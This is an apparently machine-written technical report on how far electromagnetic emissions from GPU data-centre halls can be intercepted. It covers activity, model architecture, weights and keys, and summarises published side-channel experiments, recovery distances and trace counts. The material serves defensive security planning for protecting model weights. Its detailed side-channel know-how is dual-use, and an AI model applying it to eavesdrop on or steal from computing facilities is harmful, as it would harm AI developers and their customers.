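# Estimating how far emissions from large GPU halls can be intercepted

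## What leaks from a computer hall and what interception range means

Electronic equipment unintentionally gives off energy, both as radio waves and as small voltages and currents on nearby cables and pipes. Engineers call this energy an emanation. If someone can recover the data inside the equipment from an emanation, it is a compromising emanation. TEMPEST is the US and NATO name for the study and control of compromising emanations.

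The problem is older than the computer industry. During the Second World War, a researcher at Bell Laboratories noticed that each time an encryption device for teletypewriters stepped, a spike appeared on an oscilloscope in a distant part of the lab. He found that he could read the message from the spikes. The US Army doubted that this mattered outside a laboratory, so Bell's engineers moved into a building about 80 feet (24 m) from a working Army cipher centre in New York. They recorded signals for about an hour and, three or four hours later, had recovered about 75% of the text. This account comes from *TEMPEST* (1972), a declassified article from the US National Security Agency (NSA).

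A hall that trains or runs large AI models holds thousands of accelerators, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), along with the network switches that connect them and the converters that power them, all of which produce emissions. AI developers and governments care about these emissions because a trained model is a file, and a thief who copies it can run it without the developer's restrictions. RAND, an American research organisation, listed 38 ways to obtain a model's weights (the learned numbers that hold its abilities) in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). One is the side-channel attack, which infers data from physical by-products of computing, and RAND names leaked emanations as an example.

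Side channels were one of two routes that RAND singled out because the 32 experts it interviewed disagreed about their feasibility. Nevo, the report's lead author, has since argued for taking side channels seriously. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo calls for the US government to help hardware makers adopt the government's emission-control technology, and argues that no existing facility can both make full use of the most advanced AI and defend it against the most capable states.

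### Why a working computer radiates

When the current in a wire changes, the magnetic field around it changes too, and some of the energy leaves as an electromagnetic wave. A steady current has a steady field and radiates nothing. Digital equipment switches currents constantly. Kuhn explains in *Eavesdropping attacks on computer displays* (2006) that each switch emits a brief impulse, and that shorter impulses spread their energy over a wider range of radio frequencies. An impulse lasting one billionth of a second has most of its energy below 1 GHz.

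Many circuits switch at regular intervals, and their impulses add up to steady tones at the clock frequency and its multiples. Radio engineers call these tones carriers. A perfectly steady carrier reveals only that a machine is on, but the strength of some carriers depends on what the machine is doing. When a program reads and writes memory heavily, the memory clock drives more current through the wires and its tone gets stronger, then weakens when the program does other work. AM radio carries speech the same way, by varying the strength of a carrier. Callan, Zajić and Prvulovic (2015) presented a method for finding such signals in *FASE* and traced the strongest ones in the computers they tested to voltage regulators, memory refresh and memory clocks.

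The changes in strength show up as sidebands, weaker frequencies on either side of the carrier. Suppose the activity rises and falls smoothly at a frequency f_a and changes the strength of a carrier at frequency f_c by a fraction m. Then

[1 + m·cos(2πf_a t)] · cos(2πf_c t) = cos(2πf_c t) + (m/2)·cos(2π(f_c + f_a)t) + (m/2)·cos(2π(f_c − f_a)t)

The first term on the right is the unchanged carrier. The other two terms contain all the information about the activity. A real program has no single rhythm, so its sidebands spread into a pattern of peaks and humps, which an eavesdropper tries to pick up.

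Most of what a computer emits has no such pattern. Callan and colleagues found that their test machines produced thousands of regular signals, but only a small number responded to processor or memory activity. The processors' clocks produced weak signals that did not vary measurably with the processors' work. On that evidence, the clock signals are not compromising emanations.

### Decibels, noise and two kinds of distance

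Radio levels span such a wide range that engineers express them in decibels (dB), a logarithmic ratio. An increase of 10 dB multiplies power by 10, and an increase of 20 dB multiplies power by 100 and field strength by 10. Losses that would otherwise be multiplied can be added in decibels, so the range equation is mostly a sum.

A weak signal is useful only if it stands out from the noise. The signal-to-noise ratio is the power of the wanted signal divided by the power of everything unwanted in the same band, including the receiver's own noise, broadcasters and mobile phones. For someone trying to pick up one GPU, the other machines in the hall also count as noise, which is called self-interference. Kuhn notes that some bands are full of transmitters orders of magnitude stronger than any compromising emanation, while others are quiet most of the time.

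If a computation runs many times and the recordings of each run (traces) line up, adding them together increases the signal faster than the noise. This improvement is called the processing gain. A hundred perfectly aligned traces with independent noise give 20 dB. Kuhn used a smaller gain to read text from a notebook computer 10 m away, through three plasterboard walls, in an office building with well over a hundred other computers. The notebook sent the same picture to its screen many times a second, and he averaged 12 frames, for a gain of about 11 dB.

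How fast a signal fades depends on how near the receiver is. Close to the source, in the near field, much of the energy stays bound to the equipment and the field falls off steeply; around a small loop of current, the magnetic field drops by about 18 dB with each doubling of distance. Farther out, in the far field, the energy travels as a radio wave and a doubling costs only 6 dB. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, a study of what GPUs leak about the models they run, give the usual formula for the boundary:

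R = 2D²/λ

Here D is the largest dimension of the radiating part and λ is the wavelength. A graphics card 30 cm long, radiating at 1 GHz, has a near field that ends at 60 cm. The formula is misleading for sources much smaller than a wavelength, whose near field extends to roughly λ/2π. A power converter that switches 300,000 times a second emits at a wavelength of a kilometre, so its near field extends to about 160 m. At the fence of a typical site, the gigahertz signal is already an ordinary radio wave, but the converter's signal may still be in the near field, where its strength falls steeply with distance.

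All this concerns radiated emissions, which cross open space. Conducted emissions leave along a cable, a pipe or an earth connection, and they can go farther. According to the NSA article, radiated signals from the equipment of its day reached half a mile (800 m) or more in some cases, and signals on power lines, telephone lines or water pipes reached a mile or more. In 1951 the CIA reported reading plain text about a quarter of a mile down the signal line from the same type of device that Bell had tested. The straight-line distance to the fence is a poor guide to how far conducted emissions can be intercepted, because the cable continues past it.

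### Detection range and recovery range

The interception range of an emission can mean at least two things. The detection range is the distance at which a receiver can tell that the emission is present. The recovery range is the distance at which someone can extract a specified secret from it. People who quote a single figure usually mean one of these, and the two can differ greatly.

The carrier formula gives a rough estimate of the gap. If a workload changes the strength of a memory clock's tone by 10%, an illustrative figure, each sideband has 5% of the carrier's field strength, which puts it 26 dB below the carrier. In the far field, with nothing in the way, 26 dB is a factor of 20 in distance, so if the carrier just clears the noise at 200 m, the sidebands clear it only within 10 m. A workload with an irregular rhythm would be harder to detect because its sideband energy spreads over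 more frequencies. Even at 10 m, the listener has only established that there is a rhythm, and telling one model's rhythm from another's takes a better signal.

For equal effort, secrets can't be recovered from farther away than the emission can be detected, because anyone who can extract a secret from an emission can tell that the emission is there. If a security team walks the perimeter with a simple receiver and hears nothing, it has shown only that the perimeter is beyond its own detection range. An eavesdropper who puts in more effort, by combining thousands of traces, may still recover something there from a signal that isn't visible in any single recording.

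### Four secrets

The recovery range depends on which secret is being recovered, so the secret has to be specified before the range can be estimated. The four secrets that matter for an AI hall are whether the hall is busy, the architecture of the model it runs, the model's weights, and the cryptographic keys in its machines.

Whether the hall is busy is close to a single yes-or-no fact, and it may stay the same for hours. A listener can average the signal over all that time and does not need to tell machines apart, because every machine that starts work adds to the evidence. This information should therefore be detectable from farther away than anything else the hall leaks. It may also be the least worth protecting from radio interception, since a busy hall draws more power and needs more cooling, and both can be visible from outside.

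A model's architecture is its plan, meaning the number, types and sizes of its layers. It might fill a few pages. In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026) recovered architectures from the emissions of single consumer GPUs at up to 6 m. They described the received signal as a carrier multiplied by the GPU's activity, which is the mechanism above, with each type of layer using memory differently. They did not try to recover the weights. A model cannot run from its architecture alone, but developers guard the architecture, which is hard to protect. RAND left it out of its 2024 study partly because it is small enough for an engineer to memorize and take away. In a later report on the algorithmic insights behind models, RAND judged these insights harder to protect than weights because they are so widely distributed.

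The weights of a leading model take up terabytes. RAND reports that many consider it infeasible to leak a full set through a side channel, because such channels are too slow for that much data. The results of Horvath and colleagues fit that view. They extracted weights from a small network with a probe held right at the chip of an embedded GPU module. In what they describe as an exploratory analysis, they detected leakage from a desktop GPU 100 cm away, through glass. Their work also shows why it matters to define exactly which weights are secret. Many companies adapt a public model by changing a small part of its weights, and a thief who already has the public model needs only that part.

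A strong cryptographic key can be just 256 bits (32 bytes) long, while a terabyte of weights is about 30 billion times as large. Machines also use the same key repeatedly, which gives an eavesdropper the repetition that processing gain requires. Kuhn cites researchers who used an antenna 5 m away to extract secret parameters of a cryptographic calculation from an accelerator module inside a server. RAND worries about emanations largely because of keys, which can decrypt a stored copy of the weights or let an intruder log in as someone with access to them. Half a century earlier, the NSA's historian of the subject also ranked keys first, calling the loss of keying material the worst thing that could happen. In an AI hall, the keys may be in an ordinary server processor or a network card, so a survey that covers only GPUs can miss the emission that matters most.

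The order of these four ranges is only partly known. The range for telling whether a hall is busy or idle is almost certainly the longest, and the range for recovering a complete set of weights the shortest. The results of 6 m for architecture and 5 m for keys don't establish which of those two ranges is longer, because the experiments used different machines and receiver technology about 25 years apart.

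### From a range to a perimeter

An interception range is useful when a site compares it with its controlled distance, the distance from the equipment within which the site can find and remove an eavesdropper. Officials did not make this comparison at first. After the CIA's finding in 1951, US signals-intelligence stations had to control a zone extending 200 feet (60 m) in every direction, run at least ten teletypewriters at once so that the signals would mask one another, or obtain a waiver. The NSA article describes the 200 feet as "quite arbitrary". Officials thought it was the largest zone most stations could maintain, and they expected interception beyond it to be exceedingly difficult with the instruments of the time.

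The same article describes one such zone in Japan. In 1962 an officer routinely inspecting the 200 feet around his small cipher centre there found an antenna hidden under the eaves of a carport perhaps 100 feet away. The carport belonged to a hospital controlled by the Japanese government. He reported the antenna, and counter-intelligence staff tried to watch the place overnight, but by the next day it had gone. Although the zone was 200 feet on paper, the distance within which his unit could both find and remove a device was evidently less than 100.

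Walls also change the comparison. In Kuhn's example, two walls that weaken the signal by 20 dB cut the eavesdropper's working distance to a tenth, and government zoning schemes take such losses into account. A range measured in one building, with one machine and one background of radio noise, therefore does not carry over to another. Each site needs its own estimate, for each of the four secrets, of the distance at which the secret can no longer be recovered through that building and in that radio environment.

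## How accelerators, switches and power converters emit signals

A range estimate starts with what emits, at which frequencies and how strongly. The equipment in an AI hall emits at frequencies from the 50 or 60 Hz of the mains up to tens of gigahertz.

### Activity multiplied onto a carrier

In symbols, the model that Xiao and colleagues use, a carrier multiplied by the activity of the neural network, is

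s_EM(t) = s_carrier(t) · s_DNN(t)

They model the activity, s_DNN, as a staircase. Each time the memory traffic changes, at a moment t_m, the level jumps by an amount A_m:

s_DNN(t) = Σ A_m · u(t − t_m)

The function u is 0 before the jump and 1 after it. To check the model, the researchers logged a card's memory traffic from the inside and compared it with the emission. The steps in both rose and fell together, but small details differed because computation and control logic also affect the card's emissions.

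A sharp step contains a wide range of frequencies, so the information spreads away from the carrier. In this model the field strength is inversely proportional to the distance from the carrier frequency, so it falls by 20 dB for each tenfold increase in distance. Xiao and colleagues detected the same computation everywhere they looked between 5 and 6 GHz, although the memory clocks of all five cards they tested were above 6 GHz. The model may not fully explain this, because it puts the signal 60 dB lower at 1 GHz from the clock than at 1 MHz from it. Some of what they picked up may have come from other sources on the card. Either way, a site can't remove the leak by filtering out one clock frequency.

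Activity can shift a carrier's frequency as well as its strength. Prvulovic, Zajić and colleagues (2017), in *A Method for Finding Frequency-modulated and Amplitude-modulated Electromagnetic Emanations in Computer Systems*, presented an automated search for both effects and tested it on a laptop, a desktop and a smartphone. *PhaseSCA* describes emanations that carry information in their phase, the timing of the wave, and uses them to recover a complete key for AES, a standard cipher. A survey that looks only for changes in a tone's strength would miss such signals.

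### Power supplies and voltage regulators

Rack power supplies convert mains alternating current to direct current, commonly at around 50 volts, and regulators beside the GPU chips reduce that to about 1 volt. Most of these converters switch current on and off many thousands of times a second, which produces tones at the switching frequency and its multiples, the harmonics.

The regulators beside the chips emit the most revealing signals. Callan and colleagues found that those in ordinary computers usually switch at 200 to 500 kHz. The memory regulator in one desktop switched at 315 kHz, with harmonics including 630 and 945 kHz. This kind of regulator briefly connects its supply to its output in each cycle. When the memory draws more current, the output voltage drops, and the regulator compensates by keeping them connected for more of the cycle. This changes the strength of every harmonic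 without changing the frequency.

A listener can therefore use the tone to measure power consumption from a distance. In that desktop, the processor cores, the memory controller and the memory each had their own regulator. Where the regulators run at different frequencies, a listener can follow each component separately.

The reading is coarse, though, because a regulator that switches 300,000 times a second can't follow changes that last much less than three millionths of a second. A modern GPU core goes through more than 8,000 clock cycles in that time, so individual multiplications blur together. A network's layers last long enough to tell apart. In one of Xiao and colleagues' recordings, a 12-layer network took about 0.15 seconds, or more than 10 milliseconds per layer. Regulator tones could show whether a GPU is busy and perhaps the outline of a model's architecture, but they are a poor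 way to recover its weights.

Some processors have regulators inside the chip package, which can switch far faster. Callan and colleagues cite one that switches at 140 MHz. Faster switching gives a finer reading and tends to radiate more strongly, but the smaller currents and shorter paths inside a package weaken the radiation.

A rack's power supplies carry the combined demand of everything in the rack, so they can reveal how hard the rack is working, but they mix the loads of its individual GPUs. Some of the variation in demand also passes back into the mains. *Bit2Watt* (2026) reports that deliberately manipulated GPU loads appear there as harmonics of the supply current.

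### Memory refresh and memory clocks

Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away, so the memory controller has to refresh it regularly. In the computers that Callan and colleagues tested, a refresh came every 7.8 microseconds, which produced a tone at 128 kHz. Each refresh lasted only about 200 nanoseconds, and pulses that short produce many harmonics of similar strength.

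Unlike most others, this signal was strongest when the memory was idle and weakest when it was busy, because memory traffic delays the refreshes and breaks up their rhythm. A listener could still use it to tell how busy the memory is. Callan and colleagues suggest that manufacturers could greatly reduce the leak by randomizing the time between refreshes, which existing memory standards would allow. They tested ordinary computers from 2015 and earlier. AI accelerators use other kinds of memory, which also need refreshing but have their own refresh timing, so the frequencies may differ.

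The memory clock runs much faster and is one of the main sources of emissions in a graphics card. Horvath and colleagues found that an RTX 4090, a high-end consumer card, radiated much more strongly at its memory frequency than at its core clock. An eavesdropper could use this emission mainly to learn the architecture of the neural network running on the card.

It is uncertain how far this applies to an AI hall. On a consumer card, the memory chips sit around the processor, and the signals between them cross a few centimetres of circuit board. Most data-centre accelerators have their memory in the same package as the processor, with connections only millimetres long. Short conductors usually radiate less, so these accelerators may emit less from this source than consumer cards do, but they also move far more data, which could increase the emission.

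### Core clocks

A processor's core clock drives the circuits that do the arithmetic, so its emission could in principle carry the finest detail. Callan and colleagues saw no response to processor activity in the core clocks they tested, but later work did find modulated clock signals. Zajic, Prvulovic and Chu, in *Path Loss Prediction for Electromagnetic Side-Channel Signals*, measured harmonics of a processor clock at about 1 GHz and 2.6 GHz while a program alternated between using the processor's fast memory and the main memory. The sidebands were 20 to 30 dB weaker than the carrier. This was an easy case for a listener, because the chip held a simple processor on a development board and ran no other logic.

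Horvath and colleagues used the core clock of the RTX 4090, at 2,565 MHz, because they expected it to be closer to the data than the memory clock. They ran a small language model on the card and could count the tokens (pieces of text) it generated, because each token needs a separate pass through the model and each pass was visible in the emission. The passes took longer when the card handled more requests at once. An outsider could therefore learn how an AI service is being used without learning anything about the model's weights.

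Anyone surveying a site cannot rely on the clock speed that a GPU reports to find the frequency at which it emits. In the same experiments, the card's monitoring software reported that the clock had risen to 2,865 MHz under a heavier load. The researchers found almost no signal at that frequency, while the emission at 2,565 MHz continued, only slightly weaker.

On this card, the memory clock's emission reveals which operations are running, while any trace of the weights is in a weaker signal. This is one reason to expect that an attacker would have to be much closer to recover a model's weights than to recover its architecture.

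### Spread-spectrum clocking

Manufacturers often vary a clock's frequency slightly and regularly so that it causes less interference at any one frequency. Engineers call this spread-spectrum clocking. Xiao and colleagues give the resulting carrier as

s_carrier(t) = cos(2πf_clk·t + (Δf/f_m)·sin(2πf_m·t))

where f_clk is the clock frequency, Δf is how far it swings and f_m is how many times a second it does so. The cosine still has its full amplitude, so the clock emits as much power as before. What changes is the spectrum: a single tall line becomes a row of shorter ones, spaced f_m apart.

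Callan and colleagues describe a 333 MHz memory clock that sweeps down to 332 MHz and back every 100 microseconds. The sweep spreads the clock's power over about a hundred spectral lines, 10 kHz apart. If they share it equally, each is 20 dB weaker than the original tone. At these frequencies, test laboratories use receivers that measure a band 120 kHz wide, which contains about 12 of the lines. The average power in that band is about 9 dB lower than with a steady clock.

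Callan and colleagues conclude that predictable spread-spectrum clocking does not mitigate the leak. The clock's frequency sweeps in a regular pattern, so a receiver can follow it and recover the signal at full strength, as radio engineers do with communication signals that use the same technique. An estimate of interception range should therefore use the clock's full power, with no reduction for the spreading.

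### Copper links, optical links and network equipment

Accelerators in the same rack often exchange data through copper cables. A typical fast connection carries 100 gigabits a second on each pair of wires and uses four voltage levels, so each symbol holds two bits. The connection therefore sends 50 billion symbols a second on each pair, and the signal can alternate at up to 25 GHz. The two wires of a pair carry opposite voltages, so their fields almost cancel. The remaining emissions come mostly from small imbalances between the wires and from gaps in the shielding, for example at connectors.

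These emissions in principle contain everything that crosses the link, including model weights, but the data is hard to recover. Fast links usually scramble their data, which makes the signal resemble noise. They also send filler when there is no traffic, so even the amount of traffic is hard to determine from the signal on the wire. A listener would also have to separate one pair's signal from those of thousands of others. In *Security Limits for Compromising Emanations*, Kuhn considers it unlikely that other emanations offer much more processing gain than video signals, except perhaps signals that malicious software sends on purpose. A scrambled link offers much less because its signal does not repeat as a screen's does.

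Longer links, such as those between racks, are often optical. Glass fibre carries light, not electric current, so the data inside it produces no radio emission. The equipment at each end still emits, because an optical transceiver uses electrical signals to drive a laser and turns incoming light back into current. Replacing a copper cable with fibre removes a long conductor but leaves the electronics in the network card and the switch.

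Emissions from a network card can reveal what kind of traffic it handles. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What's Your NIC Whispering?*, placed a probe close to the network card of a server hosting a working blog. They recorded emissions during normal browsing and during seven kinds of hostile activity, such as flooding the server with requests or scanning it for open ports, while legitimate visitors kept using the site. A classifier sorted the recordings into these eight categories with a macro-F1 score of 80.67%, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms and weights all categories equally. Random guessing would score about 12.5%. Overall signal strength was not enough to separate the categories, and the classifier relied on how the emissions varied over time and frequency.

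Wang and colleagues designed the system to let an owner watch for attacks without installing software on the server, but the same emission could help an eavesdropper. Training a large model alternates between computing and exchanging results over the network, so an emission that reveals the timing of a network card's bursts might also reveal that cycle. They did not recover any packet contents, and they could not attribute the signal to a particular circuit on the card. They also measured in the near field, so their score does not indicate how far away the signal could be intercepted. The patterns carried over only partly to other network cards.

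Switches contain the same kinds of components as network cards, with many more ports, so they probably leak similar signals. A switch combines the traffic of many machines, which should make any one machine's traffic harder to follow.

### The most that the equipment may emit

Rules against radio interference limit emissions from some of these sources. CISPR 32 has replaced CISPR 22 as the international standard for computers. Class B limits apply to equipment used mainly in homes, and the less strict Class A limits apply to everything else. Data-centre equipment usually meets Class A. ETSI (2015), the European telecommunications standards institute, compared the European versions of the two standards and found identical limits.

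The limits are in dBµV/m, decibels above a field of one microvolt per metre, so 40 dBµV/m is 100 microvolts per metre. In free space, a field E at a distance d corresponds to a radiated power of

P = (E·d)²/30

with E in volts per metre, d in metres and P in watts. This is the power that a source would need if it radiated equally in all directions.

| Frequency | Class A limit (dBµV/m) | Class B limit (dBµV/m) | Test distance and reading | Power at the Class A limit |
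|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30–230 MHz | 40 | 30 | 10 m, quasi-peak | 0.03 µW |
| 230 MHz–1 GHz | 47 | 37 | 10 m, quasi-peak | 0.2 µW |
| 1–3 GHz | 76; 80 after the 2019 change | 70; 74 after the 2019 change | 3 m, peak | 12 µW; 30 µW after the change |
| 3–6 GHz | 80 | 74 | 3 m, peak | 30 µW |

Rohde & Schwarz (2021), a maker of test equipment, reports that an October 2019 update of CISPR 32 relaxed the limits between 1 and 3 GHz by 4 dB. Above 1 GHz, a product must also meet CISPR's limits on the average reading, in addition to the peak limits in the table.

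For a GPU core clock at 2.5 GHz, the ceiling is therefore about 30 microwatts. A mobile phone can transmit several thousand times as much. The ceiling applies to each product as tested, so a hall with thousands of servers may emit far more in total.

These limits only partly cover the strongest sources. Below 30 MHz, the standards restrict only what equipment puts on its cables, so no radiated limit applies to the main tones of the voltage regulators and the memory refresh. Class A equipment may put 79 dBµV, or about 9 millivolts, on its mains cable between 150 and 500 kHz. The radiated limits also stop at 6 GHz, below the memory clocks of all five cards that Xiao and colleagues tested and far below the main frequencies of fast copper links. Some national rules set limits at higher frequencies.

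### Why these limits do not protect secrets

The emission limits are meant to protect radio and television reception. Kuhn explains that broadcasters aim for a field of about 50 to 60 dBµV/m in the areas they serve, and that the committee set its limits about 20 dB lower so that a computer 10 m away would not spoil the reception. An eavesdropper only has to pick the signal out of the much weaker noise in a quiet band, and a directional antenna and averaging make that easier.

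Laboratory test methods add to the problem by understating rare impulses. Below 1 GHz, laboratories use a quasi-peak detector, whose reading rises within about a millisecond and takes about half a second to fall. It approximates how much a disturbance annoys a radio listener, and it gives a lower reading for strong impulses when they are rare. An eavesdropper can still get information from those impulses. The test receiver's narrow bandwidth also understates them, because the received voltage of an impulse grows in proportion to bandwidth, while the voltage of ordinary noise grows only with the square root of bandwidth.

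Kuhn calculated that, to prevent someone from reading a computer display from 30 m away at a quiet site, emissions would have to be limited to 21 dBµV/m, measured 1 m from the equipment in a 5 MHz band. The Class B limit at the lower frequencies is 30 dBµV/m, measured at 10 m in a 120 kHz band. Moving to 1 m adds 20 dB, and widening the band adds 32 dB for impulses, giving 82 dBµV/m. This is 61 dB above Kuhn's limit, a factor of about a thousand in distance. Equipment that passes the interference test could therefore, under ideal conditions, emit pulses that someone could receive kilometres away. Class A equipment is allowed to emit 10 dB more.

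That is what the rules permit, and real equipment can be much quieter. Over a band of 50 MHz, Class B allows a peak power of about half a milliwatt. The displays that Kuhn could read clearly in his demonstrations emitted between 10 and 240 nanowatts, at least 2,000 times less. They were readable well below the limit partly because the repeated picture provided processing gain. The 61 dB gap does not carry over directly to GPUs, whose signals repeat less exactly, but the comparison shows that a certificate of compliance is no evidence that a machine is safe from eavesdropping.

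### The missing measurement

A rack's actual emissions may be several orders of magnitude below the legal limit, and there appear to be no public measurements of a data-centre server or rack from 2025 or 2026 that would narrow this range. The published GPU results come from consumer cards and a small embedded module. Even in laboratory work, the source strength is usually unknown. Zajic and colleagues name the unknown transmitted power and antenna gain as one of the main challenges in predicting range, so they measured the signal at 25 cm and used that to calculate its strength at greater distances.

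Source strength is therefore the least known input to a range estimate. Buyers can ask manufacturers for compliance reports, which show how far below the limits a product stayed. These reports would lower the upper bound on source strength at the frequencies they cover, but an interference test does not distinguish a harmless tone from one that changes with the workload. To tell them apart, a site would have to measure its own racks at close range, idle and under load.

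## What has been recovered from single GPUs, and from how far

Without measurements of whole racks, the best evidence on range comes from experiments on single GPUs. Researchers ran a known program on a computer, recorded its emissions with an antenna at a known distance, and checked how much they could recover from the recordings. Each result gives the recovery range for one particular machine, room and receiver.

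Before 2022, published attacks on GPUs required the attacker to share the machine or be able to touch it. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021) describes using a magnetic sensor to recover the structure of neural networks running on a GPU. The sensor had to be within millimetres of the card's power cable.

### What the GPU is doing

In 2022, Zhan, Zhang and colleagues reported in *Graphics Peeping Unit* what they believed to be the first physical side-channel attack on an unshared GPU from a distance. The attack relied on a power-saving feature that switches a graphics card's memory clock between a few preset speeds as the workload changes. With each switch, the card's emission at one clock frequency stops and another starts. Each web page creates its own pattern of work for the card, so the timing of the switches can identify the page.

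The researchers opened each of 50 popular websites 50 times at every antenna position. They trained a classifier on recordings from some positions and tested it on recordings from others. At 6 m, it picked the right site 93.2% of the time for an NVIDIA card in a case with a translucent side panel, and 78.3% of the time for an AMD card in an all-metal case. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time. The classifier only had to choose among the 50 sites, which is easier than identifying a page from the whole web. The office was too small to test beyond 6 m, so the experiment doesn't show where the attack would stop working.

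Metal cases and walls gave only limited protection. The all-metal case weakened the signal in some directions, but in many others the researchers could still pick it up from 3 m or more. A plaster wall weakened the signal by at most 1.3 dB, and a concrete wall about 15 cm thick by 4 to 9 dB.

The same signal revealed when someone typed, because the browser redraws a text box after each key press. On one card, Zhan and colleagues could separate keystrokes 30 milliseconds apart, but they found no sign of which keys were pressed.

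AI accelerators are rarely used to browse the web, so the most relevant result for a hall comes from the researchers' attempt to remove the leak. They fixed the clock speed of NVIDIA cards at the maximum, which stopped the switching, but a different emission then appeared. Its strength followed the card's memory traffic, and it revealed more. On one card, accuracy at distances of up to 1 m rose from 63.9% to 89.1%. A GPU running a neural network behaves similarly even when its clock speed isn't fixed, because the heavy load keeps the clock at a high setting.

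The researchers reported their findings to both manufacturers. NVIDIA replied that it continually looks for ways to reduce emissions from its boards, and AMD said it had found no effective fix.

For an AI service, the closest equivalent to a browsing history is the pattern of requests. For example, Horvath and colleagues read token counts from an RTX 4090, but their antenna was never more than 1 m from the card. There seems to be no published test of how much farther away someone could count tokens.

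### The architecture of a model

Also in 2022, Liang, Zhan and colleagues showed in *CLAIRVOYANCE* that the architecture of neural networks could be inferred from the emission that varies with memory traffic. They recorded a consumer card from 2 m away while it ran two well-known image networks, and picked out the layers by eye. A convolutional layer, which slides small filters across an image, began with a burst of memory traffic and ended with a gap. How long a layer ran gave clues to the size and number of its filters. They could still recognize the layers through a 16 cm drywall partition.

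Liang and colleagues call this work preliminary. They knew which networks were running, so they showed that the signal contained the information but did not measure how well an outsider could extract it. They could hardly tell the shortest layers apart, and with very small input images they could not distinguish the layers at all.

Xiao and colleagues have since measured how well an outsider could identify a network's layers from a card's emissions. They created 2,820 architectures with between 2 and 152 layers, some of them variants of well-known networks and others random combinations. They used 2,560 to train a program that turns a recording into a list of layers. For most of this training set they logged the card's memory traffic from the inside, which is easy to automate, and they recorded emissions for only 260. They then tested the program on emissions from the 260 architectures left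 out of training, and repeated the exercise on five consumer cards released between 2020 and 2023.

With the antenna 1 m away, the program assigned 97.6% of the moments in a recording to the right type of layer. It also correctly identified 94.0% of the layers' settings, such as filter size. A recording of one inference (one run of the network) lasted 0.12 seconds on average.

The 97.6% makes the reconstruction look better than it is, because long layers fill more of the recording and so count for more. Xiao and colleagues also counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the program's list of layers into the true one. The average was about 14 per 100 layers. ResNet-101, a deep image network, needed about 20, and variants of BERT, an early language model built from the same kind of layers as current models, needed about 9.

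An imperfect copy of an architecture can still help an attacker. To try to fool an image classifier, an attacker can build a substitute, find small changes to an image that mislead the substitute, and use the altered image on the original. Substitutes based on the recovered architectures raised the success rate of this attack by about 20 percentage points compared with using a mixed set of standard networks. The exact architectures would have done only slightly better.

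For the distance tests, Xiao and colleagues used one GPU model, the RTX 3060 Ti, and 100 unseen architectures. They measured from the side panel of the computer, with the receiver in a backpack. At 5 m, the program labelled more than 86.7% of the recording correctly and got 81.7% of the settings right. At 7 m, it labelled 42.3% of the recording correctly. They put the working distance at 6 m.

Accuracy drops more steeply than the change in distance suggests. In open space, a radio wave loses 14 dB between 1 and 5 m, and accuracy in the experiment fell by about 10 percentage points over that range. Between 5 and 7 m the wave loses only another 3 dB, yet accuracy more than halved. Reflections in a real room change these losses somewhat, but recovery evidently fails fairly abruptly beyond a certain distance. A few decibels therefore matter a great deal when an eavesdropper is near that distance,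 but little when they are much closer. In open space, every 3 dB of extra shielding shortens the distance by about 30%, and every 3 dB that an eavesdropper gains lengthens it by about 40%.

Through a wall of wood, glass or concrete, the program still labelled about 96% of the recording correctly, compared with 97.1% with a clear view. Concrete reduced accuracy on the settings the most, from 88.4% to 85.7%. The clear-view figure matches the result at 1 m, so these tests probably took place at about that distance, where the signal was strong enough to lose several decibels with little effect on accuracy. Xiao and colleagues don't report a test through a wall at 5 or 6 m, where the same wall could reduce accuracy much more.

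Radio interference had a larger effect, but only close to the computer. A Wi-Fi access point 1 m from the machine, carrying a download on a nearby channel, reduced accuracy from 97.1% to 88.4% for layers and from 88.4% to 80.7% for settings. With the access point at 2 m, accuracy was within one percentage point of the original for layers and within three for settings. Existing Wi-Fi equipment is therefore poor protection, especially since the GPU's signal covers a much wider band than one Wi-Fi channel.

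Xiao and colleagues also tried a parabolic antenna, which collects more of the signal from one direction, and report that the attack worked from more than 10 m. They call this experiment preliminary and give no accuracy for it. It shows that the 6 m limit came from the smaller antenna rather than the GPU.

### Prompts, answers and keys

The text that goes into and comes out of a language model is also secret, and it often belongs to customers. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) presents an attack on this text in models running on edge devices, which are computers outside data centres. To choose each new token, a language model multiplies its internal state by a large matrix that has an entry for every token in its vocabulary. This final multiplication is big enough to stand out in the emission, and the attack uses that part of the emission to infer the tokens. The attacker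 must first profile the leakage. The text is much more detailed information than the number of tokens, so it may not be recoverable from the distance at which Horvath and colleagues counted tokens.

Researchers have also extracted AES keys from a GPU, but only from close to the chip. Zhan and colleagues describe an earlier attack in which the attacker had to remove the GPU's heat sink and hold a probe near the chip's surface. Kuhn cites a key extraction from 5 m away, but the target was a dedicated cryptographic accelerator, so the result is a better guide to a hall's servers and security modules than to its GPUs.

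Zhan and colleagues cite work showing that when a chip combines a processor with a radio transmitter, the processor's activity can leak into the radio signal, which carries it much farther than the processor's own emission would travel. A site can avoid this by keeping wireless devices away from machines that handle keys.

### The weights

Horvath and colleagues recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small image network with their probe at the chip of the embedded GPU module. Each weight typically took 100,000 to 300,000 traces, compared with millions in earlier work. A chip uses the same weight many times during one run, and combining three of those moments reduced the number of traces needed to about 10,000 in one case. They also controlled the inputs and set most of them to zero, so that each result depended on a single unknown weight.

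The attacker finds the weight by guessing and checking. For each possible value, the attacker calculates which numbers the chip would produce from the known inputs and how much its power consumption should vary as a result, then compares these predictions with the recorded emission. The right value should match best, but the match is so faint that it only shows up over many traces.

For their tests at a distance, the researchers ran Llama 3.2 1B, a public language model from Meta with about a billion weights, on the RTX 4090. With the antenna 25 cm away, 300,000 traces were enough to show that changing one weight changed the emission. For that test the card processed 128 copies of the same input at once, which should make the effect easier to see. The test did not recover the weight's value.

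They then tried to recover individual weights from 1 m away, through glass. The card's hardware adds up eight products at a time, so each result depends on eight weights. The researchers assumed they already knew seven of them, which left 5,106 possible values for the eighth. They ranked these values using 2 million traces, recording each of 4,000 different inputs 500 times and averaging the recordings. They did this for one weight in each of three parts of the model's first layer. The correct value ranked first in one case, fifth in another and twelfth in the third.

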